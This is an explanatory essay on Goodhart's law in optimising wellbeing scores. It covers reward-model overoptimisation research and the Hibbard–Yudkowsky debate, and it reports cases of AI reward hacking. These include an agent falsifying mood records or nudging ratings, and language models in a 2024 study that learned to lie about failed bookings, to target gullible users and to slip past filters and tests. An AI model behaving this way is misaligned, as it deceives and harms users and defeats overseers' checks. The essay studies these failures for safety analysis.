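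A developer who ran pilots with up to 4 units of effort would find that the score and wellbeing agreed exactly, however large the pilots were. The model contains no noise or confounding, and the optimiser makes no mistakes about what raises the score. The score and wellbeing diverge only when the developer scales the system up, by using a more capable AI model or letting it try more messages.

The score fails later when the user's answer is harder to inflate. If each unit of effort spent inflating it added 0.25 points to the score instead of 0.5, the optimiser would keep working on the user's life until a = 16, four times as much effort as before.

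Whether further optimisation does harm or achieves nothing depends on the 0.2, the harm that flattery does to the user. If flattery did no harm, wellbeing would stay at 4 while the score kept rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the harmful case the strong Goodhart's law and the useless case the weak Goodhart's law. It proves that which one occurs depends on how often the gap between the goal and the measure is very large.

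### Rare, large errors

An optimiser can run into this problem just by choosing among finished messages. Suppose each message's score is its true benefit to wellbeing plus an error, and the optimiser keeps only messages that score above some threshold. If the error is normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a message with a very high score almost certainly has both a positive error and a large true benefit. Raising the threshold then keeps improving the selection.

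A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. City sizes and stock market returns are often approximately heavy-tailed, with a few values far larger than the rest. When a score is the sum of a normally distributed benefit and a heavy-tailed error, a huge score most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary benefit.

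The table compares the two cases. True benefits have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The normal error also has a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x³.

| Keep messages that score above | Average true benefit, normal error | Average true benefit, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
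| 30 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed error, stricter selection makes the chosen messages worse, until they are hardly better than messages chosen at random. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that if the error is independent of the true benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average benefit of the selected options approaches the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and the true benefit has no upper limit, the average benefit of the selected options grows without limit.

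A mood rating can't be wrong by 30 points, because the scale stops at 10, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this particular failure. But an app that optimises a surrogate model's predictions may not have this protection, because an ordinary regression model can predict a mood of 40 for a message unlike any it has seen.

Light-tailed error is not enough to keep the true benefit rising under harder selection if the error depends on that benefit. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which benefits are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores are noisy for mediocre options, whose benefit lies between −1 and 1, and exactly correct for all others. The highest scores come from mediocre options because noise can lift them above the excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues say the average benefit of the selected options approaches 0 as selection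 gets harder. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better mediocre options need less luck to reach a high score, but the average stops growing in either case.

### Measuring overoptimisation

OpenAI measured overoptimisation in language models of the GPT-3 generation using best-of-n sampling. The language model generates n answers, a reward model (trained to predict human preferences) scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimisation.

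To compare this with reinforcement learning, the researchers needed a common unit. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised choice of answers has moved from the original one. If the system simply keeps sampling until it gets an answer from the top 1%, the divergence is −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

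We can derive this by ranking all possible answers by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The best of n answers has rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 before selection. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the old among the selected answers. This logarithm is log n + (n − 1) × log u, and its average is log n − (n − 1)/n.

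For n = 4 the divergence is 0.64 nats, and for n = 64 it is 3.2. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to reach 10 nats. The comparison is rough, because the same divergence can bring different gains under the two methods. The "true objective" was only a better measure of human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledged may not capture what people really care about.

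Suppose an app uses best-of-n to write its morning message. For 999 messages in 1,000, the surrogate model predicts the effect on wellbeing exactly, and these effects average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The remaining message is manipulative. The model predicts it will add 1 point, but it lowers wellbeing by 0.2 points.

| Messages to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Average predicted effect | Average true effect |
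|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

A search over 10 messages rarely includes a manipulative one, but a search over 10,000 nearly always does. The model ranks a manipulative message first whenever one is included. A test on 500 randomly chosen messages would have a 61% chance of finding no error.

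*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied such curves systematically, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models to imitate it. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline smaller. The researchers thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the pattern might not hold for more capable systems.

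Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, to keep the optimised model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the surrogate predicts a gain of 1,000 points for a message that the original model would send once in a million messages. If the optimised model sends it once in a thousand, the average prediction rises by 1 point, but the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, so the penalty is almost zero. The other 999 messages are no better than before.

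However, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Their theorem implies that light-tailed, independent errors should not have produced the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the answers the reward model overrated were also worse than average, so the errors weren't independent. The manipulative message in the table, for example, is both the most overrated and one of the worst.

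### What happens at the boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent must reach a goal. They gave each world a true reward and a series of proxies, made by blending the true reward with another random reward. They trained agents on the proxies with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often a wellbeing score would fail.

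Their explanation is geometric. We can describe any policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it rises steadily in one fixed direction. The possible combinations of frequencies form a shape with flat sides, because an agent that does more of one thing has to do less of another.

Suppose an app can fill up to 8 hours of the user's week, with x hours of seeing friends and y hours of watching videos. Let

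true benefit = 2x + y

score = x + 2y

The app begins with 1 hour of each, so the score and the true benefit are both 3. The score rises fastest if the app adds 2 hours of videos for every hour with friends. This also raises the true benefit. When the app reaches 3 hours with friends and 5 hours of videos, the score is 13, the true benefit is 11, and all 8 hours are used. From here, the app can raise the score only by moving time from friends to videos. It ends with 8 hours of videos, a score of 16 and a true benefit of 8.

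The formulas for benefit and score stayed the same. They weight friends and videos differently, but this made no difference until time ran short. Hitting a limit doesn't always cause a decline. If the score's weights had been closer to those of the true benefit, shifting time from one activity to the other could have improved both.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop. Treat the weights in each formula as an arrow, (2, 1) for the true benefit and (1, 2) for the score. The angle θ between the two arrows is about 37°. The rule is to stop as soon as

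gain in score / distance moved < sin θ × length of the score's arrow

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.6 × √5 = 1.34. On the first stretch, the score rises by 2.24 per unit of distance, so the app continues. Along the boundary it would rise by only 0.71, so the app stops at 3 hours with friends and 5 hours of videos, where the true benefit is 11.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the simulated world. The rule is designed to prevent a decline for every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops when the actual true reward would have kept rising. In the example, it would stop at the same point even if videos were better for the user than the score implies.

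A developer also needs an upper limit on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with an expensive but accurate evaluation, such as expert judgement. For wellbeing, even the most careful evaluation is another proxy. If the true θ is larger than the developer's limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

### More data and different curves

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They consider a reward model that learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and an optimiser with a KL budget of K nats. In a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, they prove that the improvement can't exceed

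σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With a small budget, more data doesn't raise the limit, and with little data, more optimisation doesn't either. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the budget only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

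Because of the logarithm, even a large increase in data helps only a little. If every answer is relevant, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about a quarter.

One test of the rule used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and much smaller models as proxies, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward and log M itself explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies, the square root fit significantly better. The data clearly rule out gains that grow in direct proportion to M.

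In these experiments the comparisons came from the gold model and any mistakes in them were random, so more comparisons brought the proxy closer to the truth. If users consistently prefer flattery, more comparisons from them teach the model to prefer it too. The result therefore suggests how slowly more data corrects errors caused by having too little, but it isn't evidence about removing a bias that the data share.

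Larger models may also help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that larger judges and larger optimised models are both associated with higher gold scores. But it fits six coefficients to only 16 configurations, and cautions that this doesn't establish a universal law.

Researchers have also questioned how typical the rise and fall is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says overoptimisation persists across reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences and best-of-n selection, and treats it as a structural problem of optimising proxies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a rise and fall. A score that is always exactly 1 point too high still ranks all inputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Citing Khalaf and colleagues (2025), the paper lists four possible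 patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

The last two patterns are a problem for a developer who plans to watch wellbeing and stop optimising when it begins to fall. If wellbeing declines from the start, the best decision is not to optimise at all, and if it declines and then improves, stopping at the first bad result would be a mistake.

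### Does a close approximation do any harm?

There is a simple argument that a good enough score is safe however hard an algorithm optimises it. Suppose the score is never more than ε points away from wellbeing, for any input the algorithm could choose. Let x be the input with the highest score and y the input with the highest wellbeing. Then

W(x) ≥ M(x) − ε ≥ M(y) − ε ≥ W(y) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because x has the highest score. So choosing the option with the highest score loses at most 2ε of wellbeing compared with the best option. If the mood rating were always within 0.1 points of wellbeing, the chosen suggestion would be at most 0.2 points worse than the best one. That loss could cancel the whole benefit in the running example, but it would be too small to do anyone serious harm.

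On this view, serious harm comes from inputs for which the score is badly wrong, and small errors elsewhere matter little. The effort model fits this well. The gap between M and W is 0.7b, which is zero throughout the pilot and 3.5 points at 9 units of effort. In the best-of-n example, the surrogate's average error is about 0.001 points, but its error for the manipulative message is 1.2. A developer who reports only average accuracy on familiar messages has not tested the proof's assumption.

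The same reasoning leads to the objection that the geometric account may assume away the hardest part of the problem, because it assumes a known limit on the angle between the score and the true reward. That limit does address unfamiliar situations, since the angle covers every action in every situation, including those that have never occurred. Two rewards can agree about everything the app has done so far and still be far apart by this measure, so a small angle is already a strong claim about unfamiliar situations. The geometry explains why a decline happens and how to avoid one given a reliable limit, but pilot data can't establish that limit, so developers of wellbeing apps don't have it.

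### What the score leaves out

The philosopher Sven Neth attributes the problem to the features a proxy omits. Neth's paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, builds on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020). In the model, the value of a situation depends on several features, and improving any of them uses up limited resources. The proxy counts only some of these features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when an optimiser reaches the highest possible proxy value, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted feature and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy counts.

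Neth illustrates this with two features, x and y, whose sum is the true value. Let x be how pleasant the user's evenings are and y how much control they have over their own life. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A user at x = 3 and y = 3 has a total of 6. The best possible total is 6.64, with both features at 3.32. If the app optimises only x, the user ends up at x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. A user who starts at x = 2 and y = 2 has a total of 4, so optimising only x slightly improves that user's total.

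Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition under which such optimisation becomes harmful. Neth argues that the condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, which they can't for the second user. Neth also argues that it is too strong, because it excludes any theory of wellbeing that limits how bad a life can get, even though optimising a proxy can clearly do harm on such a theory.

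Neth's own condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and any possible situation with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. The first user meets this condition and the second doesn't. When it holds, optimising the proxy all the way must eventually leave the person worse off than doing nothing. The condition requires only ranking situations as better or worse, not measuring wellbeing in points.

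Actual Balance seems plausible for many people's wellbeing. Somebody with a reasonable amount of friendship, autonomy or honesty in their life would probably lose more from having none than they could gain from more pleasant evenings. A strict hedonist would disagree about autonomy and honesty, except where losing them makes life less pleasant.

The argument concerns only the end point of optimisation. As Neth acknowledges, it doesn't show how soon the harm begins, and optimising a proxy may help for a long time first. In the model, the optimiser also controls every feature. Neth accepts that an optimiser with less control might never drive the omitted features to their minimum, but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

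In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, in their model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. They also prove that a proxy with little information can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. An app that can only choose between suggesting a walk and a phone call is probably well within the safe range, but a chatbot that can say anything to a user for hours every day has far more ways to raise the score.

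## Could an optimiser raise the score without improving the life?

An optimiser can raise a wellbeing score by changing the record, how the person answers, or what the person wants, any of which may leave the person no better off. In simulations, language models rewarded for users' approval have learned to mislead those users. A change in what people want is harder to judge, because they may sincerely approve of the result.

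Suppose the developer of the mood app replaces its simple algorithm with an AI agent that can write messages and run code. The agent could edit the database so that every 6 becomes a 9. The user would feel the same and give the same answers, so a second copy of the ratings would expose the edit.

The agent could instead change the answer, for example by claiming just before the evening rating that people with similar days usually give an 8. The user taps 8, though the day was no better than a 6. The developer might discover this by asking the same question at another time and without the message. The user would probably also withdraw the 8 if they learned that the claim was false.

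Suppose the agent spends several months persuading a user who wanted to see more of their friends that friendship is overrated and quiet evenings with the app are better. The user starts giving 9s and means them. This differs from an innocent response shift, in which the user's use of the scale drifts but their wants stay the same. A second set of ratings would match the first, and the user would give an independent interviewer the same answer. If the developer explained how the change came about, the user might say they were glad of it. Asking more questions can't settle whether the user's life has improved, because the agent has already changed the person answering them.

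A ban on changing what people want would go too far. Good teachers interest their pupils in things they used to find boring, and someone who hates running may love it after two months of training. These people would also say their earlier selves were mistaken. To tell them apart from the app's user, we need to know how the change happened and whether the new wants are worth having, and a mood rating doesn't measure either.

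### When a government keeps the score

People can distort a wellbeing score without AI. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argued in their 2007 paper *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* that a national happiness index would become unreliable once governments tried to maximise it. Governments have an incentive to manipulate any statistic that voters judge them by, and citizens have a reason to misreport their happiness once they know their answers influence policy.

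A government could raise the score without falsifying any answers by changing who is counted. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people has an average of 7.0, and the 20 respondents who are in prison average 3. If the government limits the index to people in private households, the average rises to 7.08. Citizens might also exaggerate their answers. Supporters of the government could answer 10 to make it look good, and people in a poor region could answer 2 in the hope of more funding.

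The argument is more convincing for governments than for citizens. One person who answers 2 instead of 7 lowers the average of 1,000 people by 0.005 points, so they have little to gain from lying, although people may still use the survey to express a political opinion. The mood app's user has a much stronger incentive to lie, because their ratings alone determine what the app suggests. A user who benefits from walks but finds them tiresome could stop the app from suggesting them by giving a few low ratings.

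Frey and Stutzer argue mainly from incentives, not from observed manipulation of a happiness index. They still wanted happiness research to inform public debate, with citizens deciding through democratic institutions what to do about the findings.

### Models trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if doing so earned it better feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle of conversation, feedback and training several times.

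They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
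| Advice on a risky act, such as a first cigarette | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Before training, the model gave almost no harmful replies, except in some conversations about risky acts. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training.

In the first version of the experiment, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by having only 2% of users reward them. The background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes among the 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It also learned this when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

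A calculation shows why treating the two groups differently earns the most reward. Suppose sensible users give a thumbs-up to 80% of honest replies and 10% of harmful ones, while gullible users approve of 30% and 90%. Among 1,000 users, 20 are gullible:

| Policy | Thumbs-up from 980 sensible users | Thumbs-up from 20 gullible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 784 | 6 | 790 |
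| Harmful with everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Harmful only with gullible users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The approval rate rises from 79.0% to 80.2%, which a developer might attribute to a slightly better model. Checking conversations at random may not help much. With 2% of users gullible, a sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of theirs, and will include only two on average.

Standard tests also missed the problem. Two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language often showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of users were gullible. To prevent the behaviour, the researchers mixed examples of safe replies into the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

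Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter detected lies but often missed this subtler tactic.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, but it shows that a model can produce plausible arguments about a user's wellbeing while giving advice that harms it.

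These experiments show that training can teach a model to manipulate people if manipulation is possible and earns reward. They don't show how many real people would reward it, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' reactions and chose settings where they expected trouble. The researchers call the setting with risky acts unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two turns long. The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but this was unstable and did not make the behaviour noticeably worse.

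The same behaviour appeared in several models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All these models are now old. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human judgements can teach a model to mislead the people who check its answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to manipulate than these checkers, because a user's messages give the model information about the person who will judge its reply.

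Cheng and colleagues' later experiments with newer models support one part of this account. Real people rated flattering replies more highly, even though these replies made them less willing to repair a relationship. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 also shows that a reward based on real users' ratings can change a widely used assistant. Neither case shows a model singling out vulnerable people, which models did in the simulations.

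### Hibbard's happy machines

Long before these experiments, people had proposed using human happiness as a machine's reward and worried that the machine would find a shortcut. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a version of this in a short article, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued with him about it for years.

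In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed laws for intelligent machines because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines values that would guide their learning. Engineers would first train relatively simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their reward. The reward could also include predictions of future happiness and measures of health and wealth.

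Hibbard himself saw that a machine maximising average happiness could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. With nine people at 8 and one at 2, the average is 7.4, and without the unhappy person it is 8. He suggested a mother's love for her children as a better model, because she values each child and puts her effort where it is most needed. In 2006 he proposed counting a dead person as maximally unhappy. If that means a score of 0, the unhappy person's death lowers the average in the example from 7.4 to 7.2, so the machine no longer gains from it.

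Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that things other than happy people could produce the signs of happiness. He argued that a drug could satisfy the reward, and so could vast numbers of tiny mechanical mannequins (quoted in an email by Hibbard, 2003). Hibbard replied that intelligence means predicting the long-term effects of one's behaviour. An intelligent machine would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that addiction makes them unhappy. He gave the example of his own marriage, saying that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice but would never think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

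The example shows that a mind can understand the difference between a happy wife and a recording of one. But the difference affects what Hibbard does because he also cares about his wife. A machine with the same understanding would have no reason to prefer the wife if its reward counted only the sound of a happy voice. Rewarding it for predicted happiness would help only if the prediction were about her life. If the machine instead predicted what its own voice detector would register next year, it could still earn the reward with a tape recorder.

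### What a system can recognise and what its reward counts

The debate resumed in June 2006, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that criticised the 2001 article. The draft used a story, possibly untrue, about researchers who train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network passes their tests but fails when the army tries it, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the network has learned to detect clouds. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent machine with a similar smile detector would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

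Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector that recognised human expressions better than people do and wouldn't confuse a human face with a smiley. In his summary of the dispute, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person.

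Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a real smile, but argued that it might still put them in the same category. A person can distinguish a poodle from a greyhound and call both dogs. Whether a smiley belongs in the category "smile" depends on what the category is for, and the picture doesn't contain that information.

Training examples don't fully settle it either. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible black-and-white pictures on a three-by-three grid, and 2⁵¹² ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels 100 of the pictures, 2⁴¹² of those ways still fit the labels. The learning algorithm has to favour some of them over others, and may not favour the one the teacher had in mind.

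This argument shows that correct answers in training don't guarantee correct answers elsewhere, but it doesn't show that mistakes are likely. Practical learning algorithms strongly favour some rules over others, and often generalise well to pictures they have never seen. Hibbard argued similarly in his reply of 15 June that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley isn't a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if its reward for learning categories was based on agreement with them. Hibbard seems to have the stronger case on whether a machine could learn the human category.

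However, his charge of contradiction doesn't work against his own 2001 design. In that design, a relatively simple machine learns to recognise happiness, and engineers then fix what it has learned as the reward for a more intelligent machine. The more intelligent machine may understand that the simple one is making a mistake, but the simple one still determines the reward. As Yudkowsky argued in an email of 6 June, the AI is the code, so there is no separate AI to inspect the instructions and reject the faulty ones. He also pointed out that training couldn't correct the mistake in advance, because no trainer has occasion to mark a microscopic smiley as wrong while the machine is too weak to make one.

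Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* makes a stronger objection, which holds even if the machine counts exactly those human faces that Hibbard would call smiling. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can force real faces into permanent smiles. Better recognition of smiles doesn't help, because the problem is what the reward counts. The optimiser in the effort model likewise improved the user's life only until an easier way of raising the score became available.

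A mood app rewarded for the smiles its camera detects could raise its score without improving the user's life. A poor detector might accept a photograph of a smiling person. A perfect detector would reject the photograph, but the app could still raise its score by showing the user jokes all evening, even if the user had wanted to ring a sick parent.

Smiles alone would be easier to fake than all the signs Hibbard's article mentioned, which also included voices, body language, health, wealth and predictions of future happiness. By 2006 he wanted the reward to be long-term life satisfaction. Robin Lee Powell, another participant in the discussion, objected that a machine could switch people's pleasure centres on and leave them on. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognise this as long-term satisfaction, because they associate satisfaction with being active, having love in one's life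 and doing meaningful work, and that the machine would share that judgement.

Powell then said that he wouldn't switch on people's pleasure centres because he cares about what they say they want, while the machine's only goal is to make them happy. Hibbard replied that the machine would take what people say into account, because it is an important part of how they express their emotions. This answer works as long as people's objections lower the machine's reward, but it fails if the machine can stop people from objecting.

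### Can people keep correcting the machine?

By the time of the 2006 exchange, Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition. His 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* proposed two learning processes that run at the same time. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with its judgements. The second learns how to behave, and is rewarded for human happiness as judged by the first. People can therefore correct how the machine recognises happiness after it has become powerful.

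Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the older proposal. He argued that the machine could produce tiny loudspeakers that chirped their approval, just as it could have produced tiny smileys. Hibbard's appeal to human consensus answers this version of the objection. People agree that a loudspeaker isn't a person, so a recogniser that has learned this wouldn't count its chirps.

But the consensus doesn't protect against persuasion of real people. Suppose 40 out of 100 people would call a life of permanent mild sedation happy, and 60 wouldn't. If the recogniser follows the majority, the machine can't earn its reward with sedatives. Once it has persuaded 11 of the 60, it can, even though everyone consulted is human and the recogniser reports their opinions correctly. Hibbard wanted the machine to keep learning because people's expressions of happiness may change as they evolve, but it would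 also learn from changes it had caused.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) dismissed this family of scenarios as incoherent. He argued that a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If the programmers told it that its plan was a terrible mistake, it would take this as evidence of a fault. A machine that answered "I don't care" would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. Loosemore expected such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

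Loosemore also suggested checking code, a separate part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. He quoted Yudkowsky's 2011 warning that a machine built to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains, and asked why a machine instructed to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them first. This is a fair point, because an instruction to ask first and obey the answer forbids acting without permission, while a goal of satisfying the programmers rewards anything that produces satisfaction.

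Loosemore's general conclusion doesn't follow, though. A chess program can be very uncertain about which move is best while its goal of winning stays fixed. A machine can likewise allow for errors in its beliefs and still have no reason to change its reward. The programmers' protest would matter only if they had designed the machine to treat their protests as evidence about what it should pursue, or if protests lowered its reward.

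Loosemore also blamed the scenarios on one kind of design, in which the machine manipulates explicit logical statements and maximises a calculated utility. He preferred systems of many simple interacting parts, like the brain, whose goals depend on many weak constraints. Modern language models are closer to the second kind. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiments still learned to manipulate users when this improved their feedback. These models were far from superintelligent, so the results don't refute Loosemore's prediction, but they show that avoiding explicit logic isn't enough to prevent the problem.

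Each improvement to the proposal made the target harder to fake. Yudkowsky's outline for the wiki entry *Happiness maximizer* lists a similar series of targets, from smiley faces through pleasure and happiness to "true happiness". If the target is what people consider a happy life, a machine can still meet it by changing what they consider a happy life.

### Whose standard should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the value of taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions,

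R_θ(s, a, s′)

where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the situation and θ. The same event can then be worth 8 points to a person in one state of mind and 4 to the same person in another.

If one plan is best by every standard the person could come to hold, the system should follow it. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no such plan exists. Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first theory is worth −100 by the standard he holds at the time, and each later one is worth +100, so the total becomes positive at the third round. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, a system that maximises the total of his reactions over three or more rounds will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

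The mood app could face a milder version. Suppose the user rates evenings with friends at 8 and evenings of online videos at 4. Left alone, the user sees friends one evening in eight. The app could arrange for this to happen one evening in four, or it could talk the user into preferring videos and then offer them every evening. After the change, the user would rate videos at 7 and evenings with friends at 6. The average ratings would be:

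| Plan | By the original standard | By the changed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.50 | 6.88 |
| Arrange more evenings with friends | 5.00 | 6.75 |
| Change the user's taste and offer videos | 4.00 | 7.00 |

If the app changes the user's taste, the recorded average rises from 4.5 to 7. Nearly all of this 2.5-point gain comes from switching standards. By the original standard, the user's evenings are half a point worse than without the app, and by the changed standard they are only about 0.1 points better.

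Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the system:

| Objective | Standard that judges each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person holds at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The one the person holds at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The one the person held at the start | Can lock in early views |
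| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better ones |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, with its natural development left unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current one, for the next step only | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
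| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

In the mood app, the real-time and final objectives both favour changing the user's taste. Carroll and colleagues think that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to the real-time objective. They compare the way chatbots are usually trained to the final objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

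The initial objective gives a better result here, since it favours more evenings with friends. But it would be a poor objective for a therapy chatbot. If a client starts out with unhealthy beliefs about themselves, the chatbot would keep supporting these beliefs after the client had begun to question them.

Judging outcomes by a person's original standard can even lead the system to change that standard. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He hasn't pursued it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, and every further step is worth −10 to him. By his original standard, the assistant should keep him writing poetry indefinitely. The natural-shifts objective can lead to the same mistake, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition.

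The constrained objective avoids influence by forbidding any plan that alters how the person's standards develop. This can rule out ordinary help. For example, the app could not arrange evenings with friends if seeing them more often would make the user fonder of them, because that would count as influence.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence if nobody the person could become would object. A plan π must satisfy

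EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

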